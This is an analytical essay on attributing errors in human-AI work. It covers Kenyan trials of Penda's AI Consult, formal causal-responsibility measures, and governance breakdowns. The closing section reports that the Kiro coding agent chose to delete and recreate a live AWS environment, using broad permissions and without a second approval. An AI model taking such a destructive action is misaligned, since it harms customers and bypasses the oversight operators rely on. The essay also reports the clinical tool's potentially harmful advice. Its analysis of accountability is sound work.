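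The kappa values, from 1,387 visits that two physicians rated independently, are low. For treatment, a kappa of 0.22 means the two agreed on whether there was an error about 61% of the time, when chance alone would give about 50%. This weakens the comparison between the groups only slightly, because the raters didn't know which group a visit came from. Random disagreement should affect both groups equally and, if anything, make the difference look smaller. Low agreement is a much bigger problem for anyone reviewing a single visit, who has to establish that there was an error before asking what caused it.

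The raters also saw only the notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the control group. A clinician who told a patient when to come back but didn't write it down could lose marks for treatment, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping. When Korom and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the visits, its ratings showed a larger reduction in treatment errors, 21.5%. They acknowledge that clinicians who work with a language model may learn to write notes that a language model rates highly.

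The groups also differed in coaching and time per visit. After the induction month, Penda coached the clinicians who had alerts and told each one how they ranked at resolving red alerts. During induction, treatment errors had been only 4.3% lower in the group with alerts (95% confidence interval −3.0% to 11.1%). Clinicians with alerts also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. The 12.7% reduction in treatment errors is therefore the combined effect of the software, the coaching and the extra time.

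### What the hidden alerts revealed

Penda's managers tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last output in at least one category was red. At the start, it was 35% to 40% in both groups. It later fell to about 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the control group, a figure that could be calculated only because of shadow mode. In the first month, the two groups were nearly the same, so the managers inferred that clinicians either weren't seeing the alerts or weren't acting on them. When the managers watched clinicians at work, they found that the software was often too slow.

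In the AI group, the share of visits where the first output was red in at least one category fell from 45% at the beginning of the study to 35% at the end. In the control group, it stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians in the AI group seem to have learned to avoid the problems that trigger alerts, though some may only have learned which details the software checks for in the notes.

Using the same clinicians with their alerts switched off as a baseline would therefore have missed what they had learned from the tool. The control group is a better baseline, but many of its clinicians had probably learned something from the tool too, because clinicians at all of Penda's clinics could use the first version in 2024.

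The colours tracked the quality of treatment. Raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits left in red for treatment, 54% of those left in yellow and 34% of those left in green. Errors in the choice of tests did not clearly vary by colour.

The 34% matters because a green tick can mislead clinicians. If a clinician would have rechecked a prescription but moved on because she saw a tick, her mistake is an AI-influenced omission error. Penda's data could help researchers measure this. They would take visits in which the clinician first entered a wrong treatment and the software rated it green, then compare how often clinicians in each group corrected the mistake. If those who saw the tick corrected mistakes less often, it was probably giving them false reassurance.

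### The 12 safety reports

Any member of Penda's staff can report a safety concern, including a near miss. They filed 12 reports during the study. For each one, reviewers looked at what AI Consult had displayed, or would have displayed:

| Finding | Control group (alerts hidden) | AI group (alerts shown) |
|---|---|---|
| An alert might have prevented or reduced the harm, but the clinician didn't see it or didn't follow it | 3 | 3 |
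| The AI failed to suggest a safer alternative | 0 | 3 |
| The AI couldn't have helped, for example because key details were missing | 2 | 1 |
| The AI's advice caused harm | Not applicable | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 7 |

Two of the patients died. One was a young adult in the control group who had chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The software had generated several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but they were hidden from the clinician. The case shows the risk of shadow mode when nobody monitors the hidden output for emergencies. The other was an infant in the AI group with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, for whom the software had recommended oxygen. This happened early in the induction period, when red alerts didn't appear reliably. Penda didn't yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them, so nobody can tell whether the clinician ignored the alert or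 never saw it.

Even "might have prevented" gives the software too much credit, because clinicians would probably have ignored some of the hidden warnings. Once the tool was working well, clinicians who could see the alerts still left visits in red, about half as many as clinicians who couldn't see them.

The zero in the table means that reviewers found no reports in which the AI's suggestions had created a new risk. This measure includes commission errors but not omission errors. In three of the seven reports from the AI group, the software had given no adequate warning: a peptic-ulcer misdiagnosis in a child, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and a positive test for a stomach infection that the clinician missed. Korom and colleagues write that AI Consult didn't change the course of these visits. They may be right, but nobody observed the same visits without the software, and a clinician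 who expects a red alert when something is wrong may check less carefully.

Seven reports are also very few. If the AI caused a share *p* of such events, the chance that none of seven would be its fault is

(1 − *p*)⁷.

The probability of finding zero in seven drops to 5% when *p* is about 35%. The result is therefore compatible with the AI causing up to about a third of reported events (a one-sided 95% limit), even if the reviewers judged every case correctly and the reports were a random sample of all such events. The reports were not a random sample.

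If the error rates in the rated sample hold for all visits, clinicians made treatment errors in more than 12,000 visits during the seven weeks after induction. Staff filed 12 reports in the whole study, fewer than one for every 1,000 of those visits. Most of the errors probably did no lasting harm, and the reports are meant for serious concerns, so this isn't a reporting rate. But if AI Consult had misled clinicians in a few hundred visits, the 12 reports could easily have included none of them.

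Clinicians clicked "thumbs down" on 1,069 of the AI's responses. Some of these clicks will have been about alerts that were correct but annoying. A reviewer looking for bad advice would still have more to examine there than in seven reports. One clinician wrote in a survey that the tool "improves quality but also can mislead".

### Harmful advice from the first version

A direct review of the AI's output found more cause for concern. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians examine 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when Penda's clinicians were still using the first version of AI Consult. In every visit, the clinician had asked the AI for its most comprehensive advice, several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests and treatments. The physicians compared the notes from before the request, the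 AI's answer and the final notes.

The researchers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%, 95% confidence interval 6.5% to 9.3%). The final notes fully or partly reflected that advice in 67 of these visits. The AI helped remove all or part of an existing risk in 118 visits. By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on 58% of the potentially harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice.

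These 67 cases should not all be counted as AI-influenced errors. The researchers audited the cases rated as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. An error that was in the notes before the AI reviewed them is more likely to be independent, unless the clinician would otherwise have corrected it. This may also explain part of the gap between 58% and 22%, because a clinician "adopts" a bad endorsement by doing nothing but has to change her plan to benefit from good advice.

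Even so, some of the 67 were probably AI-influenced. In one visit, the clinician followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. To count such cases, reviewers would need to separate final notes in which the AI introduced the error from those in which it left an existing error uncorrected. They would also have to account for clinicians who changed their minds without prompting from the AI and introduced a new risk, as happened in another 13 visits.

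The review had no control group, and clinicians chose when to ask for advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, a study of the same version, found that some clinicians skipped the tool when confident in their own judgement. The reviewed visits may therefore have been harder than average.

The result also depends heavily on who is judging. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 99 of the first version's outputs and rated none unsafe. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two reviews must have used different standards or looked at different kinds of output. In the later review, one evaluator raised 10 of the 37 major safety concerns.

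*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites the 7.8% as a sign that good average performance can obscure rare harm. The follow-up gives this concern some support. Physicians considered advice in 67 sets of notes dangerous, but the follow-up found that no patient had come to harm from the advice. A system that recorded only harm would therefore have recorded no cases.

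### The trial that followed patients

A later trial tested whether the second version made any difference to patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Nature Medicine, June 2026). It randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which group the patients were in phoned them on days 3 and 14. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care and suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

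Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio, however, was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the AI. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, the AI group had 1,088 patients and the control group 401, while at another the figures were 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted ratio accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, so it is the better guide.

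The estimated effect of AI Consult was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range runs from 13 fewer to one more, so the result is inconclusive. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

The groups may also have been more alike than planned. Clinicians from both groups worked in the same buildings and could talk to each other. A configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool. The trial also started four days after the 2025 study ended, so some of the control group had probably just spent weeks working with the alerts.

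The result is consistent with the fall in errors. In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the AI, and those of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Treatment failed for about one patient in 50, while the raters in the earlier study found a treatment error in about half of all visits. Most patients with minor illnesses recover whatever the clinician prescribes, and a few get worse even with correct care, so treatment failure is an insensitive measure of the errors the AI prevents and causes.

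The trial searched for serious harm more thoroughly than the earlier study, which relied on voluntary reports. It recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospitalisations and six deaths), or about 3.4 per 1,000 patients, compared with 0.3 safety reports per 1,000 visits in the earlier study. The two figures measure different things, since a hospitalisation may involve no error, but they show how much more researchers find when they phone patients.

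A study physician reviewed each event with the principal investigator, and an independent panel of Kenyan family physicians then made the final decision on whether the AI had caused it. The panel linked none of the 33 events to AI Consult. The article does not describe the test used for a causal link, and refers to the trial's protocol for details of the safety monitoring. This kind of judgement is hard to make blind, because a reviewer has to see what the AI displayed to decide whether it contributed to a death, and that reveals the patient's group. By contrast, panel members judged whether a treatment had failed from summaries that left out the group and the AI's output.

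In the main analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. By the same calculation as before, finding no AI-caused events among the 14 is compatible with the AI causing up to 19% of such events. Comparing the two groups avoids having to judge individual cases, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 has a confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the AI could have cut serious events by more than half or nearly doubled them.

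The panel also reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts and rated 42 (4.2%) as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 674 of these involved advice the panel had not rated unsafe or inappropriate, so the clinicians had most likely ignored good advice or followed only part of it. The review covered only red alerts, so it does not show how often a green tick was wrong.

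### Who paid for the research

OpenAI, which supplies the model, funded the 2025 study. Several of its employees are authors, and the company selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Other authors work for Penda. The raters had little opportunity to favour the tool because they didn't know which group each case came from or what the study was for. The reviewers of the safety reports weren't blinded in this way, because they had to look at the AI's output. Penda's own quality team reviews all such reports.

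The Gates Foundation funded the later trial, and PATH, a health organisation in Seattle, sponsored it. Agweyu and colleagues declare that two of them, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult, but had no role in the trial. Independent physicians judged the outcomes.

### From alerts to proposals

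AI Consult mostly checks decisions that clinicians have already entered. Many other tools propose a diagnosis, a dose or a draft before the user has written anything, so the results from Nairobi may not apply to them.

One reason is that commission errors take more effort with AI Consult. If it raises a false red alert about a correct prescription, the clinician can acknowledge it and move on, and she makes a commission error only if she goes back and changes something. If a tool fills in the prescription for her, she can accept a wrong dose with one click, while correcting it takes more work. People correct wrong suggestions less often when correction takes more effort, so tools that propose decisions will probably cause more commission errors than AI Consult does. This is only a difference of degree, since each AI Consult alert also suggests an action, and clinicians in the trial could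 copy parts of the AI's suggestions into their notes.

Omission errors may be more similar, because a green tick and a draft that leaves out a possible diagnosis can both falsely reassure a clinician.

Penda could also use its records to estimate how often the model's alerts cause errors. It can view the notes sent to the model, the model's output and the final notes for more than 8,000 calls a day. It could take a sample of red alerts, have physicians judge the entries before and after each one, and count the changes from right to wrong. The control group's records would show how often clinicians make such changes without seeing an alert. A hospital whose software writes the first draft can't do this, because it has no entry that the clinician made before seeing the software's output.

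## Formal measures of causal responsibility

Suppose an AI wrongly reports "no cancer", a radiologist accepts the report, and a tumour goes undetected. Reviewers later establish that she would have missed it without the AI. Classifying this as an independent error is right for a hospital deciding whether to withdraw the software. But if she accepted the report without looking at the scan, it seems wrong to say that the AI had nothing to do with the miss. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed definitions of causation for such cases, and measures of how much each party contributed.

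### When either mistake would have been enough

Lawyers often use the "but-for" test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The definition of an AI-influenced error relies on the same test. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a well-known example in which the test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw fails the test because the bottle would have broken without it, yet her throw clearly caused the bottle to break.

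Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl deal with this by using structural equations to describe how each event depends on the others. They then test whether removing an event changes the outcome while some other facts stay fixed. In the 2015 version, investigators may fix those facts only as they actually were. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so if that fact stays fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives. Her throw is therefore a cause. Billy's throw is not, because removing it never changes the outcome, whichever facts stay fixed.

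The same reasoning applies to the radiologist who didn't look. She never misread the scan, because she never read it. If we hold that absence of a misreading fixed and remove the AI's report, the miss no longer occurs. The AI's report therefore caused the error, even though the error is independent. Her inability to spot such tumours did not cause it, because she never examined the scan. This pattern, in which one cause acts before another can, is called preemption.

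Now suppose she did read the scan and saw nothing, and that her hospital recalls patients only if both the radiologist and the AI find something suspicious. Correcting either reading alone would have changed nothing, so the outcome is overdetermined. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the two mistakes together are a cause, and each is only part of it. Under the two earlier versions, each mistake is a cause by itself.

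The hospital can't distinguish these two cases from a log of the AI's output and the final decision. It would also need to know whether the radiologist opened the scan before she accepted the report.

Researchers still disagree about how to define actual causation. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) discusses critics' example of a gang killing in which Halpern's definition makes the gang leader the only cause of the victim's death. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on the 2015 version of Halpern's definition but cites revisions and alternatives published as recently as 2025.

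### Counting the changes that would make a party decisive

A definition of cause gives only a yes or no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn it into a score. If a party's action was a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + *k*),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the action decisive. If the action wasn't a cause, the score is 0. For example, when a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other people must switch sides before any one vote decides the result, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters scores 1.

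Suppose an AI proposes a wrong dose, a doctor signs the order and a pharmacist dispenses it. If any one of them had acted correctly, the patient would have been safe. Each failure is decisive without any other change, so *k* is 0 and each party scores 1. In the overdetermined cancer case, the AI's report becomes decisive only after someone corrects the radiologist's reading. Here *k* is 1, so the AI and the radiologist each score 1/2.

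The AI's score is less clear in the case of the radiologist who didn't look at the scan. The AI scores 1 if reviewers may imagine that it gave no report and she still didn't misread the scan, even though they have already concluded that she would have misread it. If they reject that situation as unrealistic, they must also change her ability to spot the tumour, and the AI scores 1/2. Chockler and Halpern find the same two possible scores for Suzy. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses a refined definition that takes account of what is normal, but reviewers may also disagree about what is normal.

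The measure also ignores the size of a contribution. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can hold 999, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses. They give both people a score of 1/2, but by their own definition both score 1, because removing either load would have saved the porch. They suggest giving the loads different weights, but that formula also gives both people 1 when both loads are necessary. It would distinguish them only if either load alone were enough to break the porch, and the scores would then be 0.9 and 0.1.

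Chockler and Halpern define a separate "degree of blame", which is the responsibility a party should have expected before acting. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

A doctor's degree of blame depends on what she knew about the AI. Suppose she accepts a proposed dose and believes the software is wrong for one in 100 such patients. If accepting a wrong dose would always make her fully responsible for the harm, her degree of blame is 0.01. But if the supplier warned that the software is wrong for one in five children, and she should have read the warning before treating a child, her degree of blame is 0.2. Chockler and Halpern note that legal arguments may depend on what she should have known. Degree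 of blame is narrower than blame in the ordinary sense because it leaves out her intentions and the alternatives she had.

Reviewers can use the same kind of average when they don't know what happened in a particular case. In another example, a farmer's insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and the neighbour catches a cold that costs $300. If the spray never prevents colds, it caused a third of the colds among people exposed to it, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3 and his share of the cost is $100. The 1/3 is the probability of necessity for a population, applied to one person.

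### Shares that add up

Chockler and Halpern's scores don't have to add up to 1, because investigators calculate each party's score separately. In the dosing example, the AI, the doctor and the pharmacist each score 1, for a total of 3. A doctor who alone caused the harm would also score 1, so investigators can't tell from her score whether she was the only cause or one of three parties whose failures were all necessary.

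The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, does produce shares of a whole. Investigators imagine correcting the parties' behaviour one at a time, in every possible order. A party's share is the average amount of harm that its correction removes:

share of *i* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

Here *n* is the number of parties, *S* is any group that doesn't include party *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the harm avoided by correcting that group. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

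If all three failures were necessary for the wrong dose to reach the patient, the first correction always prevents the harm. Each party is corrected first in a third of the possible sequences, so each has a share of 1/3. If either of two mistakes would have been enough to cause the harm, only the second correction prevents it. Each party is corrected second in half of the sequences, so each has a share of 1/2.

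| What the harm required | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| The AI, the doctor and the pharmacist all fail | 1 each (total 3) | 1/3 each (total 1) |
| Either the AI or the radiologist fails, and both do | 1/2 each (total 1) | 1/2 each (total 1) |
| The pharmacist fails, and so does at least one of the AI and the doctor (all three do) | Pharmacist 1, AI 1/2, doctor 1/2 (total 2) | Pharmacist 2/3, AI 1/6, doctor 1/6 (total 1) |

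Every order starts with the full harm and ends with none, so the reductions in each order sum to the full harm. The Shapley values are the averages of these reductions across all orders, so they also sum to the full harm.

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic apply this method to teams whose members make a series of decisions. They restate a proof that only the Shapley value meets three conditions: the shares add up to the total loss, parties who contribute equally get equal shares, and a party's share depends only on how much its correction would help, never falling if it would help more. The Banzhaf index, a similar measure that gives every group *S* the same weight, can assign more than the total loss. In the last row of the table, it gives the pharmacist 3/4 and the other two 1/4 each, for a total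 of 5/4.

The Shapley value has its own drawback, because a party's share of the errors can rise when that party performs better. Suppose a doctor always follows an AI and gets 70 of 100 cases right. If she ignored it, she would get 80 right. With a perfect AI, she would get all 100 right by following it and still 80 by ignoring it. While she follows the existing AI, the Shapley value assigns five of the 30 errors to her and 25 to the AI. If she starts to ignore it, only 20 errors remain, but ten of them are assigned to her. Her share doubles even though she made a sensible choice, because a perfect AI would now help only if she went back to following it.

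Triantafyllou and colleagues propose another method that never penalises a party for improving the team's results, but it leaves some of the loss unassigned. They also argue that a party shouldn't receive a larger share of the loss just because investigators are unsure how it behaves. In their simulations, the methods that assigned more of the loss were typically less robust to this uncertainty. An organisation with poor records may therefore have to choose between a method that leaves some of the loss unassigned and one that assigns more of it less reliably.

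### How much a final say contributes

The measures above explain an outcome that has already happened. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, instead estimate how much a person contributes on average over many decisions. When an AI makes a recommendation and a person takes the final decision, they define the human share as

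H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*).

*Z* is the final decision and *Y* is the AI's recommendation. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. The denominator measures an observer's uncertainty about the decision, and the numerator measures the uncertainty that remains after the observer sees the recommendation. The human share is 1 if the recommendation gives no information about the decision and 0 if it always determines the decision.

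Suppose an AI recommends recalling half of all patients, and a radiologist follows its recommendation 90% of the time, whether or not it recommends recall. Once the observer has seen the recommendation, the uncertainty about her decision falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so her share of causal responsibility is 47%. If she follows the recommendation 99% of the time, her share is 8%.

Douer and Meyer need four inputs to predict a person's share of causal responsibility before anyone uses a system: how common the thing to be detected is, how well the person can detect it, how well the machine can, and the values assigned to each kind of right and wrong decision, for the person and for the machine. Their example is a weapon that identifies possible targets and a human operator who decides whether to attack. They measure detection ability as the average difference in how targets and harmless objects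 appear, relative to the random variation within each group.

If the machine's detection ability is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share of causal responsibility falls below 20%. If it is more than three times the operator's, the share is close to zero. When the two are equally good, the share is 40% to 60% if both are accurate and 60% to 80% if both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to what the operator can see. The operator also relies less on the machine if its weighting of mistakes differs from the operator's. With a machine three times as good, a large difference in weighting raises the operator's share from below 10% to between 40% and 50%.

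Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop doesn't guarantee that the human has much influence. An operator who can overrule every recommendation may still contribute very little, and could face undeserved legal liability when the system fails.

However, the measure shows only how much a person's decisions differ from what the AI's output predicts, not whether those decisions are correct. A radiologist who overrules 10% of recommendations at random has the same share as one who overrules only the wrong ones. The measure also counts only what the person adds beyond the AI. If a radiologist and an AI independently read every scan correctly, her share is 0, although she would have made the same decisions without the AI.

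The predictions also depend on the strong assumptions that operators know how good the machine is, use its advice optimally, have information that the machine lacks and behave the same way over time. The last assumption is unrealistic when operators are learning to trust a new tool.

Real people may not meet these conditions, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, distinguish between the share of responsibility the model predicts, the share they calculate from people's observed decisions, and people's own sense of responsibility. The three could easily differ. Someone who too often overrules a better-informed AI has a larger measured share than the model predicts. Someone who accepts almost all of the AI's advice has a small measured share, but may feel fully responsible because she made the final click. *Operator Responsibility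 for Outcomes* (2019) describes its demonstration of the model as a proof of concept and a first step towards measuring responsibility in real systems.

### Decisions that depend on earlier decisions

In most workplaces, people and software respond to what others have already done. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) adapts the definition of cause to such sequences of actions. In its model, each party has a policy, a rule for what it does given the information it has.

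Triantafyllou and colleagues use a story to show how their definition of a cause differs from Halpern's 2015 definition. A bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or his wine, and chooses the water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under Halpern's definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition excludes the bodyguard's choice because changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim.

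Another of their examples translates easily to medicine. Suppose software enters a wrong dose in a patient's chart in the morning, and would have entered it at noon if it hadn't already done so. Preventing the harm requires changing what the software does both times, so Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the software a responsibility of 1/2. If it would have made the mistake only in the morning, its score would be 1. Software prone to repeating its mistakes would therefore get a lower score. Triantafyllou and colleagues' version doesn't reduce a party's score for further mistakes it would have made itself, so the software scores 1 either way. Their version also averages over the causes in which a party took part, with weights that investigators choose.

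The researchers tested the definitions on 250 simulated card games, looking for the choices that had prevented two teammates from winning. In a five-round game that ended in a draw, they found 19 combinations of causes and circumstances that explained the result. As they counted more details of these combinations, responsibility shifted from one player towards the other. Correcting what they considered mistakes in the older definitions changed the players' responsibility scores by a maximum total of 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method.

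The researchers could do all of this because they knew the rules of the game, each player's policy and every chance event, so they could replay a game with the same cards and change a single choice. A hospital can't replay a patient's case this way. It would also need to know what the doctor would do in every situation, not only what she would have decided without the AI in one case. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a faster search to find the causes, but this doesn't supply the information a hospital lacks.

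### Whose causal model?

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) applies structural causal models to people who work with AI, using two kinds of counterfactual. An interventional counterfactual changes an action and leaves everything before it the same, such as supposing that the doctor had rejected the advice. A backtracking counterfactual looks for earlier conditions that would have led her to reject it, such as more time or a clearer display. Backtracking counterfactuals may be more useful to someone redesigning the work, but they require an even more detailed account of why she acted as she did.

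Reviewers can agree on every recorded event and still assign the AI very different degrees of responsibility. In the methotrexate example, a doctor renewed a dangerous daily dose after reading the same dose on the patient's pill bottle and in the AI's advice. One reviewer compares the AI's answer with a proper warning, which would have made the doctor call the previous clinic, so the AI scores 1. Another compares it with having no AI and believes that either the bottle or the advice alone would have persuaded her, so the AI scores 1/2. A third also compares it with having no AI but believes that she had made up her mind before she read the advice, so the AI scores 0.

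Shapley values also depend on whom the reviewers include. If the AI, the doctor and the pharmacist all had to fail for the harm to occur, each has a share of 1/3. If reviewers add the clinic that left out the frequency and whoever labelled the bottle, and both errors were also necessary, each share falls to 1/5. A supplier could therefore reduce its share by persuading the reviewers to list more parties, even though its software behaved the same way. Reviewers who publish a score should also publish the causal model behind it and show how the score changes under the main alternatives.

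The measures may be more useful for designing checks than for attributing past errors. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to assess how well a system tolerates faults. If an AI warning, a doctor and a pharmacist would each have stopped a wrong dose, each has a responsibility of 1/3 for the patient's safety, and any two of them could fail without harm. If only the pharmacist would have stopped it, her responsibility is 1 and the hospital has no backup. Calculating these values also requires a causal model, but the hospital can test parts of it with planted errors.

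Measures of causal responsibility do not determine who deserves blame. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a child who pokes a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father. The child's causal responsibility is 1, but his degree of blame may be 0 because he had no idea what would happen.

The scores also don't correspond to the percentages of fault that a jury might set, or to what each party must pay. Chockler and Halpern note that in American tort law, one wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't necessarily shrink because another also caused the injury. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, Suzy and Billy each get a score of 1/2. But if Billy has no money, the owner may be able to recover the full $100 from Suzy.

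## Assigning responsibility when governance has broken down

To score causal responsibility, reviewers need to know what each party did and what each was supposed to do. They may know neither after a governance breakdown, because the roles, records, permissions or checks that should have controlled the AI were missing or people ignored them. Each kind of breakdown distorts attribution differently.

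### What each breakdown hides

If there is no log of what the AI advised and when the doctor saw it, reviewers can't test whether the doctor would have made the same error without the AI. Even if a trial has shown that 40% of similar errors are AI-influenced, reviewers can't tell whether a particular error is one of them.

When a lawyer pastes a question into an unapproved chatbot on her own phone, her firm has no record of it and will probably treat a resulting mistake as an ordinary human error. Secret use also distorts the firm's measure of how often people make errors without AI. Suppose people who work alone make errors in 8% of cases, and people who secretly use a chatbot make them in 14%. If half of the supposedly unaided staff use one, the firm will measure an unaided error rate of 11%. An approved tool with an error rate of 11% would then seem to add no errors, although it adds three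 percentage points.

When a reviewer has too little time, the record still makes it look as though she checked the work properly. Suppose a senior engineer has two hours a day to approve 60 changes that an AI has drafted. She has two minutes for each, and when a bad one gets through, the record shows an AI's proposal and a human's approval. If no engineer could have found the fault in two minutes, her carelessness didn't cause the error, even though the record may suggest it did. A more careful engineer would have approved the change too, so the workload needs to change. A reviewer without authority may find the fault and object, but she can't stop her manager from releasing the change anyway.

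Many checks don't happen. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. The company behind the survey sells a code-checking tool, so it had an interest in finding a problem.

Excessive permissions let a bad suggestion become a completed action. A faulty output that would be a near miss in a system requiring a second approval can be a disaster in one that doesn't. Reviewers will blame the AI if they look only at its output, or whoever granted the permissions if they look only at those.

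When a tool has no named owner, several people could have prevented an error without any of them clearly having a duty to do so. Suppose a supplier warns a hospital that its software performs badly on images from a new scanner. The radiology department, the IT department and the purchasing office each assume that another has dealt with the warning, and a tumour is missed. Reviewers can establish that acting on the warning would have prevented the error, but they can't attribute the omission to any one department, only to the hospital for not giving anyone the job.

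When records are missing, a presumption, such as treating an error as the AI's because the hospital can't prove otherwise, may be a fair way to decide who pays, but it is poor evidence of what happened. If a hospital counted every undocumented error as AI-influenced, the total would mostly reflect the quality of its record-keeping.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, customers in one of the two mainland Chinese regions of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, lost access to Cost Explorer, a service that tracks their cloud spending. Two months later, the Financial Times published an account from four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, they said the interruption lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding tool that can act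 on a user's behalf, make changes. The tool had determined that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported that AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson had also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting.

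Amazon and the newspaper disagree about less than the headlines suggested. As TechTarget noted, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. They directly contradicted each other only about another incident, which the newspaper had presented as a second AWS outage involving AI. Amazon called this "entirely false". GeekWire later updated its article with a spokesperson's explanation that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon was therefore disputing where the event happened and had not shown that it never happened.

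Amazon attributes the December outage to an account's permissions, while the Financial Times's sources attribute it to the plan to delete the environment. Both explanations can be true. In the newspaper's version, the outage required the plan, an account with permission to carry it out, and the absence of a second approver. Changing any one of these would probably have prevented it.

"User error" also leaves open which user made the error. The engineer who ran Kiro may have set the account's permissions, or someone else may have set them months earlier. In the second case, the engineer could have used the tool as intended, and whoever managed access would have made the mistake.

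Amazon is right that, given the permissions, any tool could have caused the same problem. If an account can delete a live system, a person can do it with a typed command. But this shows only that an engineer could have made the error without AI. To call the error independent, Amazon would have to show that this engineer would have made it without AI. The engineer might have, since deleting and rebuilding an environment is a normal way to fix some faults in cloud systems. It is also possible that any experienced engineer would have repaired the fault in place and never considered deleting anything.

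Some kinds of evidence would help to decide:

| Evidence | Points to AI influence if | Points to an independent error if |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and tickets from before the Kiro session | The engineer had planned a smaller repair | The engineer had already planned to delete and rebuild |
| Instructions to Kiro | The engineer asked for a fix and left the method open | The engineer asked for the deletion |
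| Kiro's settings and approval screens | Kiro never asked, or described the deletion unclearly | The engineer approved a deletion that they had intended all along |
| Similar faults that engineers fixed by hand | They nearly always repaired the system in place | They often deleted and rebuilt it without a second approval |

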